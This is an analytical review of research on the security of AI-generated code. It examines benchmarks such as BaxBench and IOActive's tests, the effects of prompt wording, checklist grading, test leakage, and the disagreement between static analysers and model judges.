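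The rule covers `unwrap()` and `expect()`, which Rust programs commonly use to take the result of an operation that might fail. Both stop the program if the operation failed. The researchers have a reason to flag this, because an attacker might stop a server by sending it damaged messages that cannot be decrypted. In a short demonstration program, however, stopping on an error is normal and doesn't reveal the key or the message. The checker classifies these cases as CWE-252 (unchecked return value), although both functions do check the value.

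The 57% is therefore a fair estimate of how often these programs would halt on a bad message, but most readers would probably take it as the rate of weak encryption, which it estimates poorly. One of the four prompts also told the models not to use `unwrap()` on cryptographic operations, so comparing prompts by this rate would partly measure which models had been told the rule.

The 3.6% is also uncertain, because it rests on two programs and has a 95% interval of 1.0% to 12.1%. The checker may also have missed some flaws, since it caught only 14 of 18 known misuses in a validation test. It raised no false alarms there, but the test included only two secure programs.

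Another problem with the sample is that Elsayed and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0. At this setting a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so ten answers to the same prompt may be almost identical. The DeepSeek results fit this explanation. All ten samples compiled in each of two combinations of prompt and method, giving 20 programs, and none compiled in the other six.

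The study may thus contain closer to 24 distinct results than 240, but its statistical tests treat the programs as independent. For example, the plainest prompt had the best compilation rate, 21 of 60, against 17 of 60 for the security-focused prompt. Ten of those 21 came from a single DeepSeek combination. If that combination had failed, the plainest prompt would have dropped to 11 of 60.

The table of compilation rates by model and method also uses the wrong denominators. It lists 60 programs for each model-method pair and 120 for each model, but the study design yields only 40 and 80. With the correct denominators, GPT-4o's compilation rate on AES-256-GCM is 45%, not 30%, and DeepSeek's is 50%, not 33%. The overall rates are correct.

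### Grading login systems against a list

An authentication system, which establishes who a user is, needs more than correct API calls. In *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) examined nine large Java systems and found that standard cryptography often comes from libraries, while developers have to write much more of the code for session handling and access control themselves. Testing individual API calls would miss many of the mistakes in that code.

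Some API studies report higher misuse rates because they count missing protections as misuse. Mousavi and colleagues found misuse in every program they graded for fingerprint login and for OAuth, a system for signing in through another service such as Google. Several of the OAuth faults were omissions, such as a missing parameter that guards against forged requests. The fingerprint programs failed because they did not also use the fingerprint to unlock a cryptographic key, which Google recommends. The 100% rate for fingerprint login is based on only about nine programs.

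Some researchers go further and grade a whole login system against a list of controls, or protective measures. Dora, Lunkad and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code*, asked five chatbots for a secure login system for an online shop and checked the code for 48 items. Adding up their category counts gives these scores:

| Model | All 48 items | Without 12 header items | 8 session items | 10 input items |
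|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 42% | 56% | 88% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 47% | 88% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 44% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% | 36% | 38% | 80% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 23% | 31% | 50% | 30% |

The ranking differs between parts of the list. Gemini is best at session security, which protects a user who has already logged in, but shares last place on input checks. The reverse is true of Claude.

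A quarter of the items concern HTTP security headers, which are instructions a website sends to the browser, such as which scripts it may run. No model set any of them, so every model lost a quarter of the possible score. Administrators often set these headers in the web server's configuration, outside the code the researchers graded.

The list also counts some omissions several times. A site without a content security policy, the header that restricts scripts, fails four items. A site without multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, fails three, because questions about the type of second factor and the backup codes still count when they don't apply.

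Some scored items do not clearly improve security. Dora and colleagues give credit for requiring regular password changes and a mix of letters, numbers and symbols in passwords, though they note that NIST advises against both rules. A system that follows NIST's advice therefore scores lower than one that enforces these rules.

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, used a newer list of 34 controls, based on NIST's guidelines and other good practice. They asked five AI coding assistants for a small Python application with registration, login and dashboard pages. Each control earned one point if complete, half a point if partial and nothing if missing.

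The basic prompt asked for a simple, production-ready application and did not mention security. The next version added the word "secure". Another included a summary of the NIST guidelines, and in the final round the assistants reviewed their own code against that summary and revised it.

The effect was clear for account lockout, which blocks a user after repeated failed logins. None of the five assistants included it with the basic prompt. One did with the word "secure", four did with the NIST summary and all five did after the review. The summary calls for a limit on failed logins but does not mention a content security policy, which only two of the five assistants ever set.

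Singh and colleagues conclude that repeated self-review is strictly required for comprehensive security. The study is too small to establish this, since it appears to have only one program for each combination of assistant and prompt. The prompt also contained many of the answers the graders were looking for, as in Lu and colleagues' test with misuse patterns.

### Should a missing control count as a flaw?

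Seven of the 34 controls are multi-factor authentication, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps out automated logins), four browser headers and a policy on requests from other websites. The basic prompt includes no request for any of them. An application that perfectly implemented all the other controls but none of these seven would score 79%.

Singh and colleagues have good reason to count controls that the prompt did not request. Beginners do not know which protections to ask for, and the prompt specified a production-ready application. Limiting password guesses seems a fair requirement for any public login page.

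The case for multi-factor authentication is weaker because a second factor changes how people use the site, and the prompt asked for something "simple and straightforward". The NIST summary that the assistants received also allows a password alone at the lowest of its three assurance levels.

Two of the other controls can penalise sound code. One is a policy on requests from other websites (CORS), and every application lost a point for not having one. Browsers already stop other sites from reading a page's responses by default, and a CORS policy mainly relaxes that rule. Leaving it out is the safe choice for an application that doesn't need to share data with other sites.

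The list also includes a point for explicit salt generation. Modern password-hashing functions add a random salt automatically, so a program that uses one correctly can earn the point for strong hashing but lose the point for the salt. Singh and colleagues describe the missing salts as a persistent weakness of some assistants. Generating a salt by hand is, if anything, riskier, because the programmer has another setting to get wrong.

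All 20 applications passed the same nine controls, so each scored at least 26%. Some of these controls, such as creating a session, show little more than that the login page works. Adding more easy controls would raise every application's score, and adding more browser-header controls would lower most scores, even if the code stayed the same.

Even a checklist of five security flaws can support different conclusions. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build a small web application with a login, using either no AI, the free version of Gemini or the paid version. They told all participants to pay attention to security and checked the 138 working applications for five flaws.

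| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Cross-site request forgery lets another website send requests in the name of a logged-in user. Flask, the web framework used in this study, has no built-in protection against it, and nearly everyone forgot to add some, whether or not they used AI.

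Developers without AI avoided an average of 1.81 of the five flaws, compared with 2.07 for those with free Gemini and 2.26 for those with paid Gemini. Jost and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The pass rate on password storage and SQL injection was 69% without AI and 83% to 88% with it, so a test of only those two flaws would have suggested a substantial benefit. On the other three flaws, the pass rate was 14% without AI and 11% to 20% with it.

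### Human and model answers

Developers who don't ask a model may copy an answer from Stack Overflow instead. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared the two sources on 31 programming tasks, with 411 programs from nine open-weight models and 117 human answers. The tasks include storing passwords and checking JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed tokens that a server issues at login and checks on later requests. These are some of the results for Python:

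| Found in the code | Stack Overflow | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strong password-hashing function | 1 of 6 | 15 of 15 |
| Token signature verified | 5 of 8 | 16 of 17 |
| Permitted signing algorithm named | 3 of 8 | 15 of 17 |
| Token expiry checked | 2 of 8 | 15 of 17 |
| Secret key for session cookies written into the code | 0 of 3 | 11 of 14 |

The password result is the most convincing, despite the tiny human sample. Slow, salted password hashing is now standard advice, and all the models followed it, including in every JavaScript and Go program. Many popular Stack Overflow answers are old, which Rashidi says partly explains the result.

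The token results are harder to interpret. Rashidi's graders are regular expressions, which detect patterns in the text but not whether the code uses the matched features correctly. They can also miss checks that a library performs automatically, such as the expiry check that common Python JWT libraries run by default. Rashidi's example of a human answer that omits the recommended steps actually names the permitted algorithm. The models' tendency to name the algorithm also depended on the language, as only one of their 14 JavaScript programs did so.

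The human answers are also much shorter, averaging 552 characters against the models' 1,801. They are often fragments written for a reader who already has the rest of the program. A fragment will lack many protections, but it also has less need for a secret key. The models wrote complete programs and often used a placeholder such as "your-secret-key" for the key, which becomes a vulnerability if the developer forgets to replace it.

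Rashidi combines the findings into a score, which is the share of secure patterns present minus the share of insecure patterns present. For session cookies, the three secure patterns are protective settings on the cookie, and the one insecure pattern is a secret key in the code. A program with all three protections and a placeholder key scores zero, the same as a fragment with none of the four patterns. In Python, the human answers scored zero because they contained none of the patterns. The models used each of the three protections in at least half of their programs but scored −0.14.

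## Wording the prompt

The same task can test different abilities, depending on how much its prompt gives away about security. Take the function from Pearce and colleagues' wording test, which removes an e-mail address from a subscription database. Researchers could add any of these to the request:

| Added to the request | Example | Question that the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | Does the model write secure code by default? |
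| A general reminder | "Follow security best practices." | Can the model work out the risks when someone asks for security? |
| The name of the weakness | "Avoid SQL injection." | Can the model prevent a risk that someone has pointed out? |
| The grading criteria | A test that submits an address containing a quotation mark | Can the model satisfy a check that it has seen? |

The same model can produce flawed code at very different rates depending on the prompt's wording. In the Java study from the previous section, GPT-5.5 misused an API in more than a third of its programs when the prompt contained no advice, and in none when the prompt described the mistakes to avoid.

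### BaxBench's three prompts

In *BAXBENCH*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write complete backends, the server programs behind websites and apps. They paired each of 28 applications, such as a forum and a shopping cart, with each of 14 web frameworks to make 392 tasks, then ran functional tests and attacks on the generated backends.

They compared three prompts on some of the strongest models and on all the models without a separate reasoning phase. The first prompt did not mention security. The second added a general reminder: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." The third followed this reminder with a list describing each weakness that the attacks on the application would target. The table shows the results for seven models without a separate reasoning phase, as shares of all attempts. "Secure" means that the program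 worked and withstood every attack.

| Model | Works: no reminder | Works: general | Works: specific | Secure: no reminder | Secure: general | Secure: specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 48% | 43% | 34% | 36% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 42% | 38% | 22% | 23% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 39% | 39% | 19% | 21% | 28% |
| Codestral | 28% | 26% | 25% | 14% | 13% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 25% | 25% | 23% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
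| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 20% | 18% | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20% | 20% | 15% | 9% | 9% | 11% |

The general reminder changed the share of secure programs by at most two percentage points. The specific reminder raised it by two to nine points, but every model also wrote fewer working programs.

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depend heavily on which rate is used. Among its working programs, the share that an attack could break fell from 39% without a reminder to 25% with the general one and 12% with the specific one. But the share of all its programs that worked also fell by 13 points, so the share that were both working and secure rose by only four points.

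Security checks give a program more ways to fail. Some programs may also have rejected input that the functional tests expected them to accept. Running Claude inside OpenHands, an agent that can execute its code and correct it, recovered part of the loss. On the 351 tasks that the agent could attempt, it raised the share of secure programs under the specific prompt from 35.4% to 39.0%. Without a reminder, the agent did not improve security (32.9% of programs were secure without the agent and 31.8% with it).

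By contrast, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models that work through a problem in text before they answer, improved considerably with the general reminder alone. Vero and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model anticipate weaknesses that the prompt doesn't name. That is plausible, though they collected only one program per task from these models. Reasoning may also matter less in newer models, since in the Java study a general instruction roughly halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate even with reasoning turned off. However, that instruction gave more help than BaxBench's reminder because it warned against outdated algorithms.

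Security reminders greatly reduced vulnerabilities in some applications. BaxBench's Logger task asks for a server that writes users' messages to a log file. Nearly every working program was open to log injection when the prompt had no reminder, but the models mostly wrote secure versions when it had one. Veracode's prompts contain no reminder, and models pass only 13% of its log injection tasks. The BaxBench result suggests that at least some of those failures reflect the models' default behavior, and that the same models could do better if asked.

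Vero and colleagues call their specific reminder unrealistic because a developer would have to foresee every weakness in an application before the application exists, which is often impossible. They included it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve. The estimate is only an informal upper bound, because another wording might prevent the same attacks while breaking fewer programs, and would then score higher.

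### IOActive's six levels

In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a study from the security consultancy IOActive, Flood (2026) tested nine models with a larger set of wordings, covering six levels of security guidance. The tasks came from a set of 730 prompts in 27 programming and configuration languages. IOActive's own static detectors gave each program two points if it was secure, one if it was partly protected and none if it was vulnerable. The table shows the score as a percentage of the maximum, with the average calculated from Flood's figures for the nine models.

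| Guidance in the prompt | Average of nine models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o Mini | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: None | 57.0% | 55.3% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| 1: "Write secure code" | 55.2% | 59.1% | 51.1% | 53.9% |
| 2: Type of threat | 56.0% | 58.2% | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| 3: Detailed principles | 56.8% | 60.7% | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| 4: Examples of secure and insecure code | 58.5% | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
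| 5: Model reviews and fixes its own code | 57.0% | 61.9% | 54.2% | 53.6% |

Scores did not improve with each level of guidance, as Flood had expected they would. The two Claude models scored higher with every kind of guidance than without any, but five of the other seven did worst when the prompt simply asked for secure code. Flood therefore advises against asking for secure code without more specific guidance, and recommends leaving security guidance out of prompts for models that people run on their own computers.

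The evidence is too weak for such precise advice. In a separate test, Flood ran 20 models five times each with unchanged prompts at a high temperature. A model's best and worst runs differed by 6.65 points on average, about as much as the largest gain from any security wording. The main comparison was probably less noisy, because the repeated runs seem to have used fewer tasks. The gains of about six points for both Claude models may well be real. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Flood did not repeat the prompt comparison.

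The detectors are a bigger problem. Flood does not report whether any of the programs worked, so a model could score well with code that does very little. This might help explain why CodeLlama, released in 2023, beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when the prompt did not mention security. If guidance leads a weak model to write more code, the detectors can flag more of it and lower the score even if the code is no worse.

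Some conclusions also rest on very few tasks. Flood states that AI-written JavaScript database code universally lacks parameterised queries, based on 27 vulnerable programs out of 27. The main test covered 27 models and applications, so these programs all came from a single prompt. In Veracode's test, however, models passed 84% of the SQL injection tasks.

The report also contains errors that affect its advice. It says that self-review "degrades" OpenAI models by 83%, but an earlier passage shows that 83% is how much smaller the improvement was with self-review than with code examples. Two OpenAI models gained about 3.5 points with the examples and 0.6 with self-review. One of these models is labeled GPT-4 in one table and GPT-4o in another.

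Switching from direct prompts to a coding app changed the score much more than any of the six levels did. With no mention of security in the user's prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when Flood sent it the prompts directly and 78.7% in OpenAI's Codex app. Adding a "security skill", a set of specialised instructions, raised the score to 83.8%. The app may supply hidden instructions or let the model revise its work, but Flood did not test these separately. Researchers who study a coding product may therefore not know the full prompt they are testing.

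IOActive sells expert security reviews, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that prompting cannot replace them. It says it has published the prompts, the generated code and the detectors, which would let others check the scores.

### Showing the model the tests

Programmers sometimes write tests before the code, so that the tests define what the code must do. Liang, Gan and colleagues tried this with security tests in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026). They ran five models on 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks, covering nine of the 15 possible model-benchmark pairs, and generated five programs per task for each pair.

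Each task had a visible and a hidden set of tests. Both sets covered function and security, but the hidden set used different kinds of input or attack, so a model could not pass it by memorising the visible examples. One prompt contained only the task description, and another added all the visible tests. A program succeeded if it passed every hidden test.

Showing models the tests raised the success rate by an average of 19.3 percentage points across the nine combinations. The largest gain was for Qwen3-32B on the CWEval benchmark, from 22.2% to 73.3%. Seven combinations improved and two got worse. With only 31 tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant.

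Liang and colleagues also tried a general reminder on CWEval, and its effect was as inconsistent as in IOActive's test. It raised one model's success rate from 28.9% to 44.4% and lowered another's from 22.2% to 11.1%. Each rate is based on 45 programs for nine tasks.

The hidden tests show how much a score can mislead when the model has seen the grading tests:

| | Description only | Visible tests added |
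|---|---|---|
| Programs | 465 | 465 |
| Passed all visible tests | 213 (46%) | 389 (84%) |
| Of these, failed a hidden test | 12 (6%) | 73 (19%) |

If success were graded by the visible tests, showing them to the model would seem to have raised the success rate by 38 points, about twice the gain on the hidden tests. Passing a test it has seen shows that the model can write code to meet that test, but it is weak evidence that the model understands the security flaw, and no evidence that it would have thought of the attack unprompted.

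In one case, the visible and hidden tests gave conflicting results. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was shown the visible tests for tasks from the CodeGuard+ benchmark, all 55 programs it wrote passed them, but 18.2% failed a hidden test. Its success rate was 81.8%, compared with 89.1% when it wasn't shown the tests.

The hidden tests that programs failed were often variations on cases the visible tests already covered. For example, one task asked for a function that checks web addresses, and a program passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones with deeper subdomains, user details inside the address and encoded punctuation.

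The rise from 6% to 19% comes partly from models fitting their code to the examples and partly from a change in which programs passed the visible tests. With the description alone, fewer than half of the programs passed, and these were probably for the easier tasks. When the prompt included the tests, programs for harder tasks also passed, and those are more likely to fail a hidden test.

Liang and colleagues also ran the visible tests on finished programs, returned selected failures to the model and let it revise its code up to twice. Judged by the hidden tests, this fixed 80 of the 465 description-only programs and broke none. Sending the complete error logs instead fixed 83 and broke three. Neither method can help a program that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one, because the model receives no error to correct.

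BaxBench's specific reminder reveals less than this. It lists the weaknesses the attacks will target, but not the input they will use. BaxBench's results should therefore be less prone to this problem, although they still provide little evidence about weaknesses not on the list.

### Prompts tuned against a scanner

A prompt can also be tailored to the grader without anyone showing the model the criteria directly. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to improve a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The search starts with a generic prompt. The model under test uses it to write code, which the static analyser Semgrep checks. Another language model reads Semgrep's alarms and proposes changes to the prompt. The search keeps the most successful versions and repeats.

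The evaluation used 250 held-out, harmless coding tasks, ten for each of 25 weaknesses. It compared the tuned prompts with three ordinary ones: a plain request for code, a request for secure production code, and the secure-code request with information about the weakness being tested. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Even when the prompt asked for secure code and named the weakness, Semgrep flagged an average of 23% of the programs. In 12.7% of cases, a flagged program also passed its unit tests. The tuned prompts reduced the share of flagged programs by up to 48%, and Einstein and colleagues report that the models also passed more unit tests.

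The 23% probably overstates the rate for ordinary requests, because the tasks came from a search for requests that lead to flagged code. The plain request also already includes some of the security guidance, because the researchers had a language model add phrases such as "ensure input is properly sanitized" when they generated the tasks.

Semgrep both guided the search and graded the result. A tuned prompt could therefore score well by steering a model away from code that matches Semgrep's rules, even if the replacement is no safer. The unit tests help rule out prompts that merely break the code, but they cannot detect a flaw that Semgrep has no rule for.

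Einstein and colleagues also tried the tuned prompts on requests that real users had sent to coding agents. The share of programs that passed their tests without a security alarm rose by up to 13.5%. This is good evidence that the prompts work on other tasks, but showing that they work under other graders would require a different scanner or real attacks.

### Unclear and incomplete requests

A prompt can affect the security of generated code without mentioning security. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether vague requests lead to more flaws. They wrote 165 Python tasks, five for each of 33 weaknesses, and described each task at four levels of clarity. Level 0 is a complete specification from an expert engineer. Level 1 leaves out some unusual cases, and level 2 omits details such as data types, input validation and error handling. Level 3 imitates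 a beginner who gives only a general goal and sometimes contradicts it. The prompts were similar in length, and none included a request for secure code.

Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the code. An automated review checked each program against an expert checklist for the relevant weakness and counted only flaws it identified with confidence above 0.9. The rates cover only programs that met their functional requirements.

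| Group of weaknesses | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Control flow | 14.8% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 36.4% |
| Management of resources | 18.4% | 27.9% | 24.4% | 34.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
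| Comparisons | 11.3% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| Injection and related input flaws | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Calculations | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that, for every model they tested, flaws become more common as requests become less clear. This holds for the overall average, but the table shows two limits to the conclusion.

Most of the increase comes at level 3. The average, weighted by the number of weaknesses in each group, is 20% at level 0, 25% at level 2 and 35% at level 3. The criteria for level 3 require several serious contradictions as well as missing information, so the results are stronger evidence about contradictory requests than about requests that only lack detail. Contradictions also make it hard to judge whether a program met its functional requirements, a judgment that determines which programs are counted.

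The increase also varies by type of weakness. The rate for injection flaws, which many other studies test, was almost the same at level 3 as at level 0. The largest increases, about 36 points each, were in access control and in the handling of errors and unusual conditions. A complete specification often describes what a program should do when something goes wrong, and for error handling that description is the defence. Although no prompt mentions security, the clear ones probably include some of the instructions needed to avoid these flaws.

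Wang and colleagues also wrote two rephrased versions of every prompt without changing its meaning or level. Rephrasing changed a group's rate by less than six points, which is small compared with the largest changes in the table. Wording can still strongly affect the results for a single task, as Pearce and colleagues' SQL example suggests, but many of these effects cancel out across ten models and many tasks. Details unrelated to the task may also matter. The next section describes an experiment in which the security company CrowdStrike tested this.

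In BaxBench, Vero and colleagues described the same applications both in plain text and in OpenAPI, a precise format for specifying how other programs communicate with a server. The OpenAPI version raised the share of working programs by 6.8 to 9.3 percentage points in three models, and the share that were both working and secure by 2.8 to 4.8 points. Among the working programs, the insecure share barely changed, going from about 35% to 39% for o3-mini and from about 41% to 39% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The plain-text descriptions were complete, however, so this comparison does not test the effect of the missing details and contradictions that Wang and colleagues studied.

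### Completing code or following instructions

Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot unfinished programs to continue, while BaxBench gives a model written instructions and asks for a complete application. Existing code contains strong cues about how to continue, and in the SQL task Copilot nearly always followed the example of the neighbouring function. A written request for a new program removes these cues, so it shows more clearly how the model writes code by default. However, much real programming takes place in files that already contain good or bad examples.

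A security reminder also works differently in an unfinished program than in a chat prompt. In an unfinished program, it is usually a comment, which a completion model processes as part of the text to continue. A chat model is trained to follow instructions and may treat the same words as an instruction. Copilot's results with "in a secure manner" in a comment are therefore weak evidence of what a reminder does in a chat prompt.

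To measure the effect of format, researchers need the same tasks written as both autocomplete and instruction prompts. CyberSecEval comes close, because Bhatt and colleagues made one of each from every flagged passage of code. But the two prompts also differ in content, because only the instruction prompt draws on the flagged code. If its description of that code mentions the insecure method, the model under test may use that method because the prompt asked for it.

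### Are silent prompts fair?

The main argument for leaving security out of the prompt is that most users leave it out. In WildChat conversations, people who asked ChatGPT for code asked few questions about security. Flood kept security terms out of IOActive's 730 main prompts so that each would resemble a message from a developer at work. Someone who adds a security reminder is already thinking about the problem, so a test that includes one is less informative about the users most at risk.

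If a prompt doesn't mention security, the grader has to decide which protections the user expected. This objection also applies to the login checklists in the previous section. The decision is easy for SQL injection. Hardly anyone who asks for a database search wants to let strangers run commands on the database, and a parameterised query prevents this without changing what the program does for honest users.

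Other protections are harder to justify as unstated requirements. The highest failure rate in IOActive's ranking is for missing rate limits, which restrict how many requests a visitor can make, with the detectors failing 98.8% of 81 programs. Many organisations limit requests with separate software in front of the application, so Vero and colleagues discounted two scanner warnings about rate limits.

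IOActive's detectors also marked 82.2% of the relevant mobile programs as vulnerable because they lacked certificate pinning. Pinning makes an app accept only certificates or keys that its developer chose in advance. An app without this extra protection can still check certificates in the usual way. Counting its absence as a vulnerability therefore tests whether the code matches the grader's unstated preferences.

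A prompt that doesn't mention security is a fair test of whether a model avoids flaws that almost any user would reject, but a poor test of whether it adds optional protections. A single score that combines the two results is hard to interpret.

Ong and Vikati (2026) tested requested and unrequested protections separately in a study of two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. They ran 33 tests on each finished web application. Twenty-five checked requirements stated in the prompt, such as keeping ordinary users off the administrator's page. The other eight checked for protections that nobody had requested, such as rejecting a one-letter password or slowing down repeated failed logins.

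According to Amplifying's *ai security decisions*, a summary of the same test, Claude Code met 84.7% of the stated requirements and Codex met 83.3%. Each agent built six applications, and their scores differed by two tests out of 150. Scores varied far more by web framework, with 92% to 96% for FastAPI and 73% to 75% for Next.js. The agents failed about one in six requirements that the prompts stated explicitly, so the objection to prompts that leave requirements unstated does not apply to those failures.

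## Grading by reading the code: scanners, model judges and reviewers

To decide which AI-generated programs are insecure, most researchers have a tool, a model or a person read the code without running it. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 benchmarks for secure coding, and 12 grade this way. Nine use static analysers alone, one uses a language model, one uses both, and one uses human review.

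The choice of grader can greatly change the result. In one comparison, five graders graded the same 42 programs and marked anywhere from 5% to 100% of them insecure.

### How a static analyser finds a flaw

The simplest scanners look for patterns. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ones, including Bandit and Semgrep. Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree, a diagram of its statements and their parts, and runs checks on the tree. Semgrep uses rules that look like the code they should match, with gaps for the parts that vary. Either tool can flag, for example, every call to a function that runs text as a command.

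CodeQL stores the whole program in a database and can follow a value from one function to another. This is called taint analysis. The scanner needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and a list of sinks, the calls that are dangerous with untrusted data. It raises an alarm if data can travel from a source to a sink without passing through a step that makes it harmless. Here is a short example in Python:

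```python
user_id = request.args["id"]                          # source: a web visitor supplies this text
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id   # the text becomes part of the command
cursor.execute(query)                                 # sink: the database runs the command
```

A pattern rule that looks for joined text inside the brackets of `execute` would miss this flaw, because the joining happens one line earlier. Taint analysis would catch it. If the first line converted the text to a whole number, a good taint analysis would not flag the code, since a number cannot contain a command.

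### Why scanners miss some flaws and invent others

A scanner finds only what its rules cover. Dai and colleagues point out that CodeQL has no rules for many CWE entries and incomplete rules for others. Some flaws also have no pattern for a rule to match. If a program lets any user delete any other user's account, the mistake is a missing permission check, and every line present may look fine.

Short test programs can make this worse. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the task was to write a function that runs a backup script and logs the result. The model's code ran whatever script the caller named. The researchers counted this as command injection, but CodeQL found nothing, even with its extended rules for that weakness. The likely reason is that the script's name arrives as a function argument. CodeQL's standard rules mostly start from sources such as web requests, and a function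 on its own contains none. (One can also argue that the code has no flaw, because the task asked for a function that runs the script it is given.)

False alarms usually come from a risky pattern in a harmless context. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a program that writes a formatted value into a block of memory. CodeQL warned of an overflow, although the value had a known limit and the block was large enough. The manual check that identified this false alarm also found two real flaws that CodeQL had missed.

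Scanners sometimes flag a program for doing what the task requires. The BaxBench specification requires each server to accept connections from any network address, because the tests could not reach it otherwise. Semgrep has a rule against this setting, and that rule produced the most alarms when Lunghi and colleagues scanned BaxBench programs.

### Five graders, 42 programs

Dai and colleagues randomly sampled programs that the small model Mistral-7B had written after being trained with SVEN, a method meant to make its code safer. They checked the programs by hand and compared their verdicts with those of three scanners and two model judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B.

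| Grader | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed flaws | Correct passes | Marked insecure | Agreed with the hand check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 19 | 21 | 5% | 55% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 18 | 19 | 12% | 52% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 36% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 3 | 90% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. Bearer, for instance, raised 9 correct alarms and 6 false ones, so it marked 15 of 42 programs (36%) as insecure. The paper's text gives the sample size as 44, but every row adds up to 42.

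The hand check found that 21 of the 42 programs were insecure. Random guessing would have matched those results about half the time, and none of the five graders did much better. CodeQL and Qwen were equally accurate, even though one marked 5% of the programs insecure and the other 90%. Llama marked every program insecure, so its verdicts can't be used to tell secure programs from insecure ones.

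Dai and colleagues report a false positive rate of nearly 50% for the model judges, meaning that roughly half of their alarms were wrong. Qwen flagged 86% of the secure programs, and Llama flagged all of them. Qwen flagged one program for leaking sensitive information through its log, but the program did no logging. CodeQL, by contrast, missed 90% of the insecure programs.

This is a small sample from one old model. Both judges date from 2024 and worked without examples, so newer judges with better instructions should do better. But the scanners' results also differ on much larger sets. Among GPT-4o's answers to the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, CodeQL flagged 1%, Bandit 25% and Bearer 36%. On the 1,201 tasks in SecCodePLT+, they flagged 0.5%, 20% and 25%.

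One type of weakness can account for much of such a gap. In the BigCodeBench results for another model, 200 of Bearer's findings were about broken or risky cryptographic algorithms. An outdated algorithm is a serious flaw if it protects a password, but it may be harmless if the program only uses it to compute a quick checksum.

The scanners can give conflicting results on whether a change helped. PromSec is a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt to get safer code. When Dai and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, the share of programs that Bearer flagged fell from 36.1% to 31.4%. Bandit's share rose slightly, from 25.2% to 25.5%, and CodeQL's stayed the same, so only a study that relied on Bearer alone would have reported a clear benefit.

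### Matching totals, different programs

A scanner can correctly estimate what percentage of programs are secure and still misclassify a large share of the individual programs. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanners with human review on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o had written ten programs for each of 108 tasks, using a prompt that made it criticise and revise its own code. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, while Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL 80%.

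Semgrep's verdicts matched the reviewers' on only 65% of the programs, although both judged about the same number insecure. Semgrep caught 54% of the insecure programs, and 52% of its alarms were correct. It missed about 195 insecure programs and raised about 205 false alarms, and these errors nearly cancel in the total. A scanner that passed every program would have agreed with the reviewers 61% of the time.

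The reviewers looked only for the weakness each task targeted, so some of Semgrep's apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings about other weaknesses.

Firouzi and Ghafari report 61% agreement for CodeQL, which does not fit their other figures. CodeQL flagged 20% of the programs and caught 34% of the insecure ones, and 67% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply agreement of about 68%. The same calculation gives 63% for Semgrep. CodeQL may therefore have been the more accurate scanner on individual programs, even though the share of programs it flagged was off by 19 points.

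A scanner's false alarms and missed flaws may cancel out in one set of programs but not in the next. If a security reminder removes the flaws that Semgrep can detect but leaves the others, Semgrep's total will fall too far. A good match on one total is therefore weak evidence that a scanner can be used to compare prompts or models reliably.

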